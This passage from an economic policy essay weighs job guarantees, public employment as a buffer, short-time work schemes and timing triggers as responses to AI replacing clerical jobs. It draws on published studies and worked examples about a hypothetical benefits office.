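The pool of workers in Minsky's job guarantee empties when the economy recovers. If AI permanently reduces the number of office jobs, recovery may not bring back the work these people used to do, and they will leave the pool only as fast as they move into other kinds of work. The pool's size will depend mostly on how quickly they make that move.

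Suppose AI displaces 1% of all workers each year for ten years, every displaced worker takes a guaranteed job, and nobody joins the program after that. The table shows the share of all workers in guaranteed jobs.

| Share of the pool that leaves each year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| 3% | 8.8% | 6.5% |

The 20% is Levy Yeyati's assumption, and the 3% is Lehr and Restrepo's estimate for workers in disrupted occupations. Many of those workers still had their old jobs, so people on a guaranteed wage would probably move faster. The low participation of Marienthal's workers in unsubsidised jobs suggests otherwise, though they faced greater obstacles than most clerks would. At 3%, the pool would increase the government workforce of an average OECD country by almost half after ten years, and most of the pool would remain ten years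 after that.

Tcherneva replies that the guarantee is meant to be permanent. Somebody who looks after elderly people for 20 years has done 20 years of useful work, whatever their reason for taking the job. This is partly persuasive, since ageing countries will need more carers, and care aides are among the workers least exposed to AI. But if the government expects the work to last for decades, it has less reason to use a guarantee. It could recruit carers openly, choose people who want to do the work and pay them enough to stay. A guarantee would then serve the smaller number of people who could not get any other job, as it did in Marienthal.

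The money for a permanent guarantee could also go to other uses, such as keeping existing staff. Keeping the benefits office's 30 surplus clerks costs £1.29 million a year at the average civil service salary. Guaranteed jobs for all 30 would cost £936,000 in wages under the British proposal. If supervision, premises and materials added more than 38% to the wage bill, the guarantee would cost more than keeping the clerks. The guarantee becomes much cheaper if half of the clerks find something better, because the government then pays for only 15. It saves money mainly when most people don't need it, so it would save little in a severe labour shock.

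### What it means for a slowdown

Even an imperfect job guarantee has one large advantage over slowing AI adoption, because under a guarantee a clerk who can't find another job does work that software can't. A guarantee also directly helps private-sector workers such as bank tellers, whereas slowing AI in public services helps them only by reducing competition for vacancies.

Several proposals for an AI shock resemble a job guarantee. *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes publicly funded care and community work among its responses to severe disruption, in which AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. But a government that holds such a policy in reserve for the worst case may act too late. Marienthal needed two months of preparation for each group of 31 people, and Argentina gained speed by accepting very low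 pay. To have a decent scheme in the worst year of a labour shock, a government would have to set up the local committees, training courses and first projects some years earlier.

A guarantee also needs a capable administration, which a slowdown in AI adoption would make harder to provide. Officials must register applicants, match them with projects, check attendance and pay people on time. The best evidence that this matters comes from Andhra Pradesh, where a better payment system raised earnings substantially although the guarantee itself did not change. India's new law raises the share of spending for administration from 6% to 9%, and provides for mobile monitoring, biometric checks and AI analysis. Such systems can wrongly exclude people, and the Indian government has had to promise that nobody will lose work merely because an identity check is pending.

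A state that kept its own offices on paper to save clerical jobs would find a job guarantee harder to run. The 30 clerks whose work the software takes over could help, because they already know how to check entitlements, explain rules and deal with people who have just lost an income. Some of them could run the guarantee on their existing pay, though a guarantee that worked well would need fewer of them each year.

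## Does public employment absorb shocks?

A deliberate slowdown, a no-dismissal rule, extra public hiring and a job guarantee all assume that when the state employs somebody who would otherwise be out of work, total employment rises by about one job. If private firms cut posts as a result, the net gain is smaller than the number of public jobs added or kept. Most of the evidence comes from governments that took on more staff in ordinary times. A government facing a labour shock from AI would more likely keep its existing staff while firms hire less, and fewer economists have studied that situation.

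### Insurance or patronage

Many developing countries have large public payrolls, which economists usually blamed on politicians handing out jobs to supporters. Rodrik (1997), in *What Drives Public Employment?*, suggested that government jobs also act as partial insurance for the whole economy. If a country depends on copper exports and the world price falls, miners, hauliers and shopkeepers all lose income at once, so they can't insure one another. A teacher on a state salary still gets paid and keeps spending, so total income falls less in a country with more such jobs.

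Rodrik found that countries more exposed to external risk have more government jobs and that their government consumption grew faster. The link held after allowing for patronage as an explanation. But this correlation is about how governments behave, and it doesn't establish that total employment fell less where government payrolls were larger.

Later work gives some support to the idea that public employment absorbs shocks. Borge and Matsen (2004) found that it does much to offset regional shocks in Norway. American metropolitan areas with a high share of public jobs respond less to national shocks, according to research reviewed in IZA World of Labor's *The effects of public sector employment on the economy*. *Local labor market effects of public employment* (Jofre-Monseny, Silva and Vázquez-Grenno, 2018) found a smaller effect in Spain, where cities gained about one public job for every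 five private jobs they lost between 1980 and 2001.

Public jobs provide the insurance Rodrik describes because a fall in the copper price doesn't reduce the need for teachers. But AI can replace clerks in both insurance firms and benefits offices. Jobs in nursing, teaching and care would still steady the economy without any special policy, whereas public clerical jobs would do so only if the government decided to keep them.

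Ali and Elbadawi (2012), in *The Political Economy of Public Sector Employment in Resource Dependent Countries*, argue that in authoritarian oil states the jobs buy loyalty. In their model, a ruling elite receives an oil income R and hires L citizens at a wage w. If the citizens revolt, they succeed with probability p and take the oil income. They stay quiet as long as the total pay from public jobs is at least as large as the expected gain from a revolt, so the smallest payroll that keeps the peace is

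L = pR / w

With an oil income of $50 billion, a one-in-ten chance of success and a wage of $25,000, the elite needs 200,000 public jobs. If the oil price halves, it needs only 100,000. A government that followed this rule would hire most when oil was expensive, which is when households least need insurance.

The spending figures fit the model. From 2000 to 2007, the 15 largest oil exporters spent an average of $3,655 per citizen a year on public wages, adjusted for price differences, compared with $586 in developing countries without such resources. The small Gulf monarchies, which have the most oil income per person, spent the most on wages and relied less on repression than the populous Arab oil states.

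A secure public job protects a household whatever the government's reason for offering it. But relying on public employment for decades changes the jobs people look for. Between 1985 and 1992, the Kuwaiti state employed 91% of nationals, presumably counting only those in work. Ali and Elbadawi cite a 1993 study which found that most young Gulf nationals entering the labour force would consider only a government job.

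### How a public job can remove a private one

Higher pay or better security in the public sector can draw a bookkeeper away from a private firm, or lead an unemployed one to wait for a public job. Private firms then have to pay more to hire, so they create fewer jobs. Because the higher pay affects every firm that needs bookkeepers, 100 public jobs can remove more than 100 private ones.

Public services can also replace private ones. A new state clinic takes patients from private doctors, while a new court doesn't displace private business and may help firms by settling disputes faster. Finally, raising taxes to pay public salaries leaves households with less to spend, although it can also push people to look for work and accept lower pay, which makes hiring cheaper for firms.

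Algan, Cahuc and colleagues (2002) estimated the total effect of public employment on the labour market in 17 OECD countries from 1960 to 2000. On average, 100 extra public jobs eliminated about 150 private ones. Of the 50 fewer people in work, about 33 became unemployed and 17 left the labour force. This is the most alarming estimate, but they found significant crowding out only in countries where public services closely resemble private ones and public jobs are more attractive. The first condition holds for many schools, clinics and care homes, but not for most of the clerical work that AI threatens, because a benefits office has no private competitor.

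Behar and Mok (2013), in *Does Public-Sector Employment Fully Crowd Out Private-Sector Employment?*, extended the question to developing countries, using four-year averages from 1988 to 2011. In one of their main estimates, 100 additional public jobs remove 98 private ones, and unemployment stays the same. Their other main estimates range from 80 to 127 private jobs lost per 100 public jobs.

The findings on private jobs and unemployment are close to being a single finding, because Behar and Mok measure everything as a share of the labour force, and the shares of people in public jobs, in private jobs and out of work add up to about one. If 100 more people work for the state and unemployment doesn't change, private employment has to be about 100 lower. Many countries also don't report private employment, so Behar and Mok calculated it by subtracting public jobs from total employment. If statisticians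 reclassified a hospital from private to public, the data would show perfect crowding out although nobody had changed jobs.

Cause and effect can also run the other way, because governments may hire when private firms are cutting jobs. Behar and Mok control for economic growth and use earlier public employment to predict later levels. They argue that the remaining bias could go in either direction, since governments also have less money for hiring in a slump. Their estimate of near-total crowding out could be right, but it is less certain than its precision suggests.

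Shorter-run estimates are smaller. Boeri, Nicoletti and Scarpetta (2000) estimated that 3 private jobs were lost for every 10 public jobs created in 19 OECD countries. Edin and Holmlund (1997) found that extra public jobs reduced unemployment a little in the short run in 22 OECD countries, with no significant effect in the long run. Economists also disagree about Sweden. Malley and Moutos found full crowding out there, while Edin and Holmlund calculated that the rapid growth of the public sector in the 1960s and 1970s lowered unemployment by at most one percentage point, and by much less afterwards.

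### Why cities gain where countries lose

Comparing places within one country avoids some of these problems, because the places share the same laws and statistics. But governments often send jobs to struggling areas, which can make public jobs look like the cause of weak private employment. Researchers therefore look for public jobs that came to an area for reasons unrelated to its economy.

Faggio and Overman (2014), in *The effect of public sector employment on local labour markets*, studied English local authorities from 2003 to 2007. Each additional public job added 0.5 jobs in construction and services and removed 0.4 in manufacturing. Construction and services gained because public employees spend their pay locally. Factories sell most of their output elsewhere, so they gain little from this spending but still face higher wages and rents. Over the longer period from 1999 to 2007, the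 gain in services disappeared and total private employment fell.

In Spain, cities that had been provincial capitals since 1833 received more of the public jobs created after Franco's death. Jofre-Monseny and colleagues used this to estimate that each public job added 0.9 jobs in local services and construction, with no clear effect on manufacturing. But the workforce grew by 2.3 people per public job as workers moved in, so unemployment hardly changed.

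*The impact of public employment* (Becker, Heblich and Sturm, 2021) compared Bonn, which became the seat of the West German government after the Second World War, with 40 cities of similar size. Each public job removed about 0.2 industrial jobs and created just over one elsewhere in the private sector.

Studies of shrinking public sectors have found losses. *Public Sector Employment and Local Multipliers* (Senftleben-König, 2014) studied German districts between 2003 and 2007, when public employment was falling. *Life after public employment retrenchment* (Auricchio, Ciani and colleagues, 2020) examined Italian municipalities after the central government restricted public hiring. VoxEU's *Local interactions between public and private employment* gives its main estimate.

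| Study | Where and when | Private jobs per 100 extra public jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Algan and colleagues | 17 OECD countries, 1960–2000 | 150 fewer |
| Behar and Mok | 80 countries, 1988–2011 | 98 fewer |
| Senftleben-König | German districts, 2003–2007 | 74 fewer |
| Auricchio and colleagues | Italian municipalities, 2001–2011 | nearly 70 fewer |
| Boeri and colleagues | 19 OECD countries, 1985–1992 | 30 fewer |
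| Faggio and Overman | English local authorities, 2003–2007 | no clear change |
| Becker and colleagues | Bonn, 1925–1987 | about 80 more |
| Jofre-Monseny and colleagues | Spanish cities, 1980–2001 | about 90 more |

A city usually pays only part of the cost of its public jobs. In England, local taxes covered only about a quarter of local government spending, so taxpayers elsewhere bore most of the cost, and any jobs lost because those taxpayers spent less don't appear in the local figures. A city can also attract workers from the rest of the country, which a country cannot do. The gains are smaller where housing is scarce, because newcomers push up rents and employers have to raise wages. Auricchio and colleagues suggest this is one reason Italy differs from Spain.

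A national government therefore can't count on the gains in Bonn or the Spanish cities, because some of those jobs would otherwise have been elsewhere in the country. The cross-country studies probably err in the other direction. For a whole country in ordinary times, a reasonable estimate is that every 100 public jobs displace 30 to 100 private ones, with smaller losses soon after the hiring and larger ones some years later. At those rates, the benefits office's 30 surplus clerks would add 0 to 21 jobs to total employment.

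### Keeping staff while firms hire less

Public employment should crowd out fewer private jobs in an AI shock. The state takes little from the private sector by keeping clerks whom firms don't want to hire. If it keeps its staff without recruiting, it opens no vacancies for other people to wait for and doesn't start competing with private businesses, so only the tax cost clearly remains.

Behar and Mok tested whether increases and cuts in public employment have different effects, and found that they don't. So if keeping staff harms private employment less than hiring did in these studies, the reason is more likely to be weak demand for workers than the fact that the staff are already in place.

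The best evidence on weak demand comes from Lamo, Moral-Benito and Pérez (2016), in *Does Slack Influence Public and Private Labour Market Interactions?*. They examined how private employment changed after unexpected rises in public employment, and compared periods of above-average unemployment with the rest. Average unemployment was 13.8% in Spain and 9% in the euro area.

| Private jobs gained or lost per extra public job | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
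|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, high unemployment | +0.30 | +0.88 | +0.78 |
| Spain, low unemployment | −0.38 | −0.75 | −0.66 |
| Euro area, high unemployment | +1.52 | +1.04 | −3.99 |
| Euro area, low unemployment | −1.74 | −2.83 | −3.40 |

In both Spain and the euro area, public jobs helped private employment in the first year when unemployment was high and harmed it when unemployment was low. This is probably because, when many people are looking for work, firms can fill their vacancies even after the state has hired some jobseekers. The later euro-area figures are too large to take literally, since it is hard to see how one public job could destroy four private ones. The two-year gain in the euro area is also not statistically significant. The Spanish estimates are more believable, but they come from a country where unemployment is often very high.

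AI may not produce that kind of slump. A country can lose many office jobs while builders and hospitals remain short of staff and total unemployment stays low. The low-unemployment estimates might then be the better guide. But a claims clerk who is no longer needed can't quickly become an electrician, so keeping the clerk does little to worsen a shortage of electricians. Lamo and colleagues measure unemployment for the whole economy, so their results can't show which effect is stronger.

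How well public employment absorbs shocks depends on pay as well as the number of jobs. Public pay usually falls more slowly than private pay in a downturn, so public jobs become relatively more attractive just when firms are struggling. US research reviewed by IZA World of Labor found that metropolitan areas with many public jobs react less to national shocks, but those with high public pay react more. In Italy, public employees earn the same in the south as in the north, while private pay is about 10% lower in the south. One study attributes about half of the unemployment gap between the two regions to the public sector, because its pay doesn't follow local productivity.

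A government that wanted to cushion job losses with little crowding out would therefore keep its clerks but hold down their pay while private office pay was falling. The British union PCS, however, wants the gains from AI to go into better pay. Recruiting young people as well would add some crowding out, because new vacancies give other applicants a reason to wait for a government job.

Some governments have created many jobs during a slump. After German reunification, public works schemes in East Germany employed up to 400,000 people in 1992 and cushioned the rise in unemployment. In *The Government Wage Bill and Private Activity*, Bermperoglou, Pappa and Vella (2016) found that extra public employment at every level of government raises output in the United States, partly because households spend more and because more people look for work.

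### What happened when governments cut

The American federal government cut its workforce sharply in 2025, which offers a more direct test. The Washington region lost about 56,000 jobs that year, about 54,000 of them federal, according to Brookings' *After the ‘fork’*. Private employment in the region also fell, by 0.28%, so private firms did not make up for the lost public jobs. Across large American metropolitan areas, private employment rose by 0.3%. Unemployment in the region rose by 1.3 percentage points, about 3.5 times the national increase.

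By spring 2026, job losses outside the federal workforce looked larger. Yesim Sayin, who heads the D.C. Policy Center (2026), said that for almost every federal job lost, a job in another sector had also been lost. The government also cut its spending on contractors, so the layoffs did not cause all of the private losses.

*Do Federal Layoffs Have Ripple Effects on Local Economies?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2025), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found much smaller effects. It estimates that Baltimore would lose about 6.5 low-skill job adverts a month if it lost 10% of its 12,000 federal jobs. But its data end in May 2025, and more than 150,000 federal workers who had agreed to leave stayed on the payroll until the end of September. Borovičková and Macaluso expected stronger effects as the labour market weakened.

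According to Apricitas Economics, an economics newsletter, the federal workforce shrank by 277,000 in about a year, and roughly 40% of those who lost their jobs were still out of work. If that rate applied to the benefits office, 12 of its 30 surplus clerks would still be out of work, and some of the other 18 would have taken jobs that other applicants wanted. So dismissals in a weak labour market leave more people without work, at least for a year or so.

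The Italian cuts had the opposite effect on private firms, as places that lost more public jobs gained more private ones over ten years, mostly in manufacturing. Those cuts came mainly through limits on hiring, while Washington lost 14% of its federal jobs in one year. The comparison suggests that private firms can make up for much of the loss when public jobs are cut slowly through attrition, but not when they are cut suddenly. This is a stronger argument for banning dismissals while letting the payroll shrink than for keeping every post.

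### China's state employers

China has used state jobs as a buffer for decades, mainly in state-owned enterprises. These are commercial companies, not public services, but officials can influence whom they hire and keep. Wen (2019), in *The Political Economy of State Employment and Instability in China*, found that state firms prevent widespread unemployment by hiring during natural disasters and when export demand is weak. *The Political Economy of Labor Employment Decisions* reports that state firms also cut staff costs less than private firms do when sales fall. According to Yeung and He, in *Can China count on its SOEs to boost ailing employment*, state firms helped keep employment steady in the 2008 financial crisis while world trade collapsed.

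Much of this hiring is political. Wen (2022), in *State Employment as a Strategy of Autocratic Control in China*, studied it using the conflict between Uyghur separatists and the government. In years and counties where unrest was more likely to spread, state firms hired more men from ethnic minorities, the group most likely to take part. These men's wages rose and private firms hired fewer of them, so hiring meant to keep the peace crowded out private employment within that group.

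*Labor Unrest and State-owned Enterprises* similarly finds that state firms add jobs after nearby labour disputes, and that productivity suffers. They add more jobs where local budgets are sound, so the buffer is weakest where money is shortest. *The Impact of State-Owned Enterprises on China's Economic Growth*, however, reports that a larger state share is associated with faster long-run growth, and suggests this is partly because state firms invest heavily in downturns.

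From the late 1990s, the government let state firms shed workers on a huge scale. Batson (2017), in *Layoffs and the limits of state-enterprise reform*, describes research by Berkowitz and colleagues, who argue that the reform mainly relieved state firms of political pressure to employ people. Profits rose as firms dismissed staff and bought equipment, and the remaining workers earned much more. Xu and Zuo (2023), in *Liberalization to Inequality*, found that between 1992 and 2004, employment fell faster and incomes grew more slowly in areas that had depended more on state and collective firms. The buffer had postponed many of these losses, which workers then faced at once.

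State firms that rarely dismiss anyone also have few vacancies. *Labor market dynamics in urban China and the role of the state sector* (Feng and Guo, 2021) found that so few people join or leave China's state sector that long-term unemployment is high. A shortage of openings hurts new graduates most. In June 2026, with a record 12.7 million students about to graduate, the government urged state firms and internet companies to offer them more jobs (Nurmamat, 2026, *As millions graduate, China urges SOEs, internet firms to offer more jobs*). It probably included internet companies because state firms could not hire enough of the graduates.

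## Does holding on to workers help when the change is permanent?

Public jobs cushion a shock for as long as the state pays for them, but whether the people who hold them end up better off depends largely on whether their old work comes back. Most of what economists know about this comes from recessions, when governments paid firms to keep staff who had too little to do.

### Why employers keep people they don't need

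Firms hoard labour in a downturn to avoid the cost of rehiring. Suppose a clerk costs €3,000 a month, and finding and training a replacement would cost €15,000. If orders recover in less than five months, keeping the clerk is cheaper than dismissing them and hiring a replacement later. If orders never recover, the firm will never need a replacement, so keeping the clerk costs €3,000 a month and saves nothing.

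Firms sometimes dismiss workers it would have been better to keep. *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2022) gives two reasons. A firm short of cash can't pay a worker through idle months, even if the worker would earn the money back later. And if neither pay nor hours can fall, the firm may dismiss a worker who would have accepted worse terms. Short-time work helps with both problems because the state pays part of the wages for the hours the firm cuts.

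A government needs such help less, because it can borrow through a bad year and set its own staff's pay and hours, though usually after bargaining with unions. A ministry that expected to need its clerks again in two years could simply keep them on.

A benefits office that adopts AI doesn't expect to need people to sort claims by hand again. It may still want the clerk, who knows the rules and can calm an angry claimant, for other work such as checking disputed decisions. Keeping the clerk on then makes sense for as long as it takes them to learn the new job. Slowing adoption can delay that training by keeping the clerk busy sorting claims.

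### What short-time work saved

Italy's main short-time work scheme for recessions replaced about 80% of the pay that workers lost through shorter hours, up to a monthly cap. Firms paid 3 to 4.5% of the subsidy, and the labour ministry approved 99.99% of applications. To qualify, a firm needed more than 15 employees and the right administrative code, under rules from the 1970s that had little to do with business conditions in 2009. Giupponi and Landais could therefore compare eligible firms with very similar ones that the rules excluded.

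While firms received the short-time work subsidy, they cut hours per employee by about 40% and employed about 40% more people than they otherwise would have. But the subsidy typically lasted 12 months, and the extra jobs disappeared as soon as it ended. Two years after going on short-time work, people's income from work and benefits was only 65 to 70% of its earlier level. They were barely better off than similar workers whom other firms had dismissed at the start.

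The kind of firm that applied helps to explain this. The least productive quarter of firms were almost four times as likely to use the scheme as the most productive quarter, and three years later their short-time workers were doing no better than dismissed workers. At productive firms, people who had been on short-time work did significantly better than people dismissed from similar firms. The scheme also held back other employers. Where more people were on short-time work, firms outside the scheme hired less and grew more slowly, and local productivity also grew more slowly.

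Even so, Giupponi and Landais (2019), in *Subsidising labour hoarding in recessions*, judge that Italy was better off with the scheme. In their model, unemployment would have been almost 2 percentage points higher without it, but productivity would also have been about 2% higher. One reason for their judgement is that jobs were very scarce, so keeping some people in work reduced competition for the remaining jobs. Slowing AI adoption in public services relies on the same effect. The Italian result is the best evidence for this effect, though it comes from a model fitted to data from a deep recession.

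In France, short-time work measurably saved jobs only at the firms likely to be hit hardest by the 2009 recession. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work* (Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux, 2021) estimated the scheme's effects from differences in how readily local labour offices had approved applications before the recession, and ranked firms by how badly the recession was likely to hit them. In the hardest-hit fifth, each extra worker on short-time work saved 0.6 of a job in 2009, and the firms that used the scheme grew faster over the next two years. The other four fifths cut hours at public expense and saved no measurable number of jobs. Saving a job cost about 7% of a year's labour costs in the hardest-hit firms, but 45% once the spending on all the other firms is included. In Belgium, *The Impact of Short-Time Work during the Great Recession* (Bermúdez-Barrezueta, Cockx and Bijnens, 2025)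 found no significant gain in jobs at the average firm, only at small manufacturers, which are more likely to run out of cash.

A deliberate slowdown resembles a subsidy that lasts for years, so the effect of extending support matters more here than the effect of providing it at all. In December 2012 the German government unexpectedly doubled the maximum period of short-time work from six months to twelve, including for firms that had started using it after June. *Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2025) compares workers on either side of that cut-off. After a year, those with longer support were no more likely to have a job. They were slightly more likely to have stayed with their old employer and slightly less likely to have moved to a new one, but these differences are too small to be sure of.

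Wages did grow faster at firms that received the extension, by up to 5.9 percentage points over four years, because the other firms held pay down instead of dismissing people. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that when firms' support ran out between 2009 and 2021, more of their workers left, but almost all of the increase came from people moving to other jobs, even where unemployment was high. In Germany, then, longer support mostly raised wages and kept people from changing jobs. Public employers may find it harder to hold pay down in one office to save its jobs, because national agreements often set their pay scales.

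Estimates for the pandemic are larger. Aiyar and Dao (2021), in *The effectiveness of job-retention schemes*, compared German states and estimated that unemployment would have risen by a further 3 percentage points at the worst moment without the expansion of short-time work. Germany's Institute for Macroeconomics (IMK) credited the scheme with saving 2.2 million jobs, according to a news report by IamExpat (*Study*). The institute extrapolated that figure from the hours worked by people on the scheme, but the French results suggest that many of the lost hours belonged to jobs that were never at risk. The pandemic was also unusually well suited to holding on to workers, because restaurants and factories reopened. The labour economics institute IZA recommends short-time work for temporary crises but warns that it "should never be a permanent phenomenon".

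### When the old jobs don't return

East Germany after reunification is a closer parallel to what AI may do to clerical work, because much of its industry never recovered. Schäper, Wrohlich and Zinn (2026), in *Short-time Work and Unemployment*, used a household survey that has followed Germans since 1984 to match each person who went on short-time work with a similar person who didn't. Those who had been on short-time work were 2.6 percentage points less likely to have a job two years later, and 8.1 points less likely after five. The losses came mainly from the years after reunification and from workers in the east. In the 2008–09 crisis and the pandemic, the effect was close to zero.

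People on short-time work in the 1990s were lower paid than those in later crises and more like the people who lost their jobs outright, which probably explains part of the difference. Much of the rest is probably because they had no job to return to. Longer support doesn't explain it, since they spent less time on short-time work than people did in later crises. Over the whole period, people who became unemployed did far worse, with employment still 15.5 points lower after five years. The two groups differed in other ways too, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that short-time work reduced the harm to workers in the east without preventing it.

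Even decades of protection in China's state firms seem to have done little to help people leave before the mass dismissals began. Office workers may have particular reason to avoid a long wait. *The lasting earnings losses of COVID-19 short-time work* (2024), a study of Austria, found that people earned less after short-time work, and that the longer they had spent on it, the more they lost. The losses tended to be larger in white-collar jobs, though men in manual jobs who had been on the scheme for more than a year lost most. Clerks in an office that adopts AI slowly would still work full hours and stay in practice, but their skills would be worth less to other employers every year.

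### What a five-year delay buys

Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 2.7% of Americans in routine jobs moved to other kinds of work each year. If clerks moved at the same rate, about 13% would have left clerical work by the end of a five-year delay (1 − 0.973⁵). That is about four of the 30 clerks in the benefits office whose work the software could do. About 24% would have left after ten years, and half after about 25 years. Workers who faced competition from Chinese imports moved even more slowly, at 1.8% a year, or about 9% in five years.

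About 2% of British civil servants also retire each year. If that is in addition to the 2.7% who change occupation, about 21% leave clerical work in five years, much closer to the 30% of posts that the software could replace.

But these departures help only if the office doesn't replace the people who leave, and under a slowdown it has to replace them because it still does the work by hand. If 5% of its staff leave each year and it fills every vacancy, the office still has 100 clerks at the end of the delay. About 23 of them will be recent recruits to an occupation the government knows is shrinking. The software still makes 30 people surplus when it arrives.

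The office could instead install the software in stages, handing over only as much work each year as the departing clerks used to do. Attrition would bring the office down to 70 clerks in about seven years. This is a deliberate slowdown, since the office uses less AI than it could in order to protect its staff. But the public gets part of the benefit from the first year, and the office hires nobody for work that is about to disappear.

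Applicants lose out under this plan, as they do whenever employers cut posts by attrition, but they learn early that the occupation is shrinking. A government that keeps advertising clerical posts while it delays AI adoption encourages them to train for it anyway.

Time helps more if the government uses it for training. If courses and advice raised the share of workers who change occupation from 2.7% to 10% a year, 41% would have moved after five years instead of 13%, though that increase would be ambitious. According to research reviewed in Anthropic's policy framework, traditional government retraining has a mixed record, while shorter programmes linked to specific employers and industries have raised participants' incomes significantly. Intensive careers advice and job-search help bring modest gains. One American study of wage insurance suggests that it raises employment enough to pay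 for itself, but results from Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

The clerks who keep their jobs gain five more years of their usual salary. For a 60-year-old, that may last until retirement, in which case a delay is worth almost as much as a permanent job. For a 35-year-old, it postpones the search for new work until 40. A government could therefore protect the posts of staff close to retirement and move younger staff early, while they have more years to benefit from training.

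### When to start

Few proposals for slowing AI specify when to start. Anthropic's June 2026 framework does so for the American economy, using the unemployment rate as the main trigger.

| Tier | Unemployment | Examples of the proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep staff and move them to different roles |
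| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for workers in the worst-hit industries, limits on the pace of displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes, more public investment in care and community work |

In the second tier of its proposal, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that manage how quickly firms displace workers. The rules would have to apply to every firm, because one that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in a threshold that delays such rules until unemployment is very high, though it also lists taxes on AI use among the options for the third tier. The proposal is about firms. A ministry could adopt the same threshold for its own offices, but it would run into several problems.

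The national unemployment rate barely changes when a shock falls on clerks. The occupations most exposed to AI in Ahn and Carollo's data make up 4% of the American labour force. If unemployment among these workers rose by 20 percentage points, the national rate would rise by 0.8 points, leaving it far from the second tier. People who give up looking for work suffer the worst harm in Levy Yeyati's model, but they don't count as unemployed. Anthropic accepts that one number isn't enough, and wants governments to also watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income.

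An ordinary recession could push unemployment to 10% even if AI caused none of the job losses. A slowdown in AI adoption tied to that rate would then stop the benefits office from using AI software just as claims were rising sharply.

Triggers can also come too late. Anthropic makes this complaint about the American programme that lengthens unemployment benefits in bad times, and wants the extension to be automatic. Late benefits still help the people who receive them, but a late slowdown may protect nobody, because offices may already have installed the software and lost the staff. In Levy Yeyati's fast economy, displacement peaks after only three years.

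A trigger based on occupations would be more useful. A government could track how long former clerks in each region take to find work, since American and Canadian data show people taking longer to find jobs without a comparable rise in the number losing them. But monthly surveys include few people from any one occupation in any one region, and governments know little about how firms use AI. In June 2026 the British government was still asking companies to share data on how AI affects their workforce, according to *AI and the workforce* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS. Anthropic wants AI companies and firms that use AI to report such data, and wants a small government unit to track the effects in each sector.

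Better data would also let a government target a slowdown by place. The French results suggest that protection is worth paying for where a job would otherwise vanish, and wasteful elsewhere. A benefits office that employs most of the clerks in a small town is a better candidate for a slowdown than one in a capital city with many other offices. But ministers would have to explain why claimants in one town waited for a clerk while those in another got a same-day answer from software.

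### When to stop

Short-time work usually ends by itself, because firms want their staff back at full hours when orders return. In Germany, the number of people on the scheme has jumped in each crisis and then dropped. The rules have been slower to return to normal. Until the end of 2015, the law allowed six months of support, which the government could extend by decree. The government raised the limit to 18 months in November 2008 and to 24 in May 2009, then lowered it in steps to 12. In December 2012 it again doubled the limit from six months to 12, and it renewed the longer period in 2013 and 2014. Since 2016 the law itself has allowed 12 months. The limit reached 28 months in the pandemic.

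Employers and staff both gain from short-time work schemes, while taxpayers as a whole bear the cost. The French government tightened access to its scheme after May 2020, then loosened it in July under pressure from both employers' organisations and unions. In Italy, almost every firm that used short-time work did so for exactly 12 months, which suggests that employers treat the maximum period as an entitlement.

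A public slowdown would be harder to end than any of these schemes, because a recovery in orders would not make it unnecessary. The software would also keep improving, so more clerks would stand to lose their jobs when the policy ended than when it began. New York's law against replacing public employees with AI, which expires in July 2028, will be an early test of how hard such a policy is to end.

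Ending the policy in steps would avoid a sudden cut. If the benefits office had to hand over a fifth of the automatable work each year, it would lose six posts a year, only slightly more than the number of clerks who leave anyway. A government could also charge departments for delay. Bocconi University reports that Giupponi and Landais suggest making firms bear part of the cost of the Italian scheme, so that fewer apply without good reason. A ministry could likewise take the cost of working by hand out of the department's own budget, so that a manager who asked for another year would have to cut other spending.

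Anthropic has a further reason for wanting protections to end. Some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm if demand for human labour stays low, because they tie income more firmly to employment. It therefore expects to phase out some tools from the lower tiers if conditions move towards the third. Suppose AI ends up doing most office work, and a country has spent ten years protecting clerical posts. It has looked after the people in those posts but may have built little support for anyone else, and the protected staff could well oppose replacing their salaries with a payment to everyone.

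Tying income to jobs does little harm unless paid work becomes scarce, and participants in Marienthal's job guarantee valued the activity and recognition that came with a job. A government can't know in advance whether work will become scarce. Italian firms expected a short shock when the financial crisis arrived in 2008, but it turned into a double recession. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer protections that are easy to withdraw, such as a payment with a fixed end date, over a ban on software, which leaves all the reorganisation for later.

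### Work that moves to contractors

A government can easily get around a slowdown that covers only its own staff. Suppose a benefits office spends €100 to process a batch of claims by hand, and a contractor using AI charges €70. A ministry under pressure to save money can give the batch to the contractor. The clerks then lose their work to AI, while the government can still truthfully say that its own offices have not automated it. Tax and benefits offices don't compete for customers, but they can lose tasks to contractors, and in that respect Anthropic's argument about firms that slow down alone applies to them.

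The government could require its contractors to work without AI as well. A company that processes claims for both insurers and ministries would then have to run two systems, and would charge more. Officials would also struggle to tell whether a person or a program had drafted a letter. It would be easier to ban an office from outsourcing any task it is protecting from AI. That would close the most obvious loophole, but the office couldn't bring in outside help when a backlog built up.

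*The world needs AI-furlough to save middle classes* (Kaminska, 2026), a column in The Daily Telegraph, takes a different approach to contractors. It proposes compensating people whose labour AI has replaced inside a firm, whatever kind of contract they had. Britain's pandemic furlough scheme paid the wages of idle staff, but the proposed "AI furlough" would not keep anyone in a job. Firms that replaced people with AI would have to give them shares that pay dividends, in proportion to their former salaries. Taxpayers would pay nothing because the firms would create new shares.

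Existing shareholders would pay, because they would own a smaller part of the company. Kaminska expects the gains from AI to cover this comfortably, and wants firms to automate only where the returns will last. The obligation would work much like the tax on automation that Beraja and Zorzi recommend, except that the people who lost their jobs would receive the payment directly. But a firm might owe nothing if it replaced clerks with AI only as they left, or if it stopped taking on trainees, and most of the effect of AI on employment so far has come through reduced hiring. A firm could also claim to have dismissed people for some other reason. And the shares would be worth little if the company later failed.

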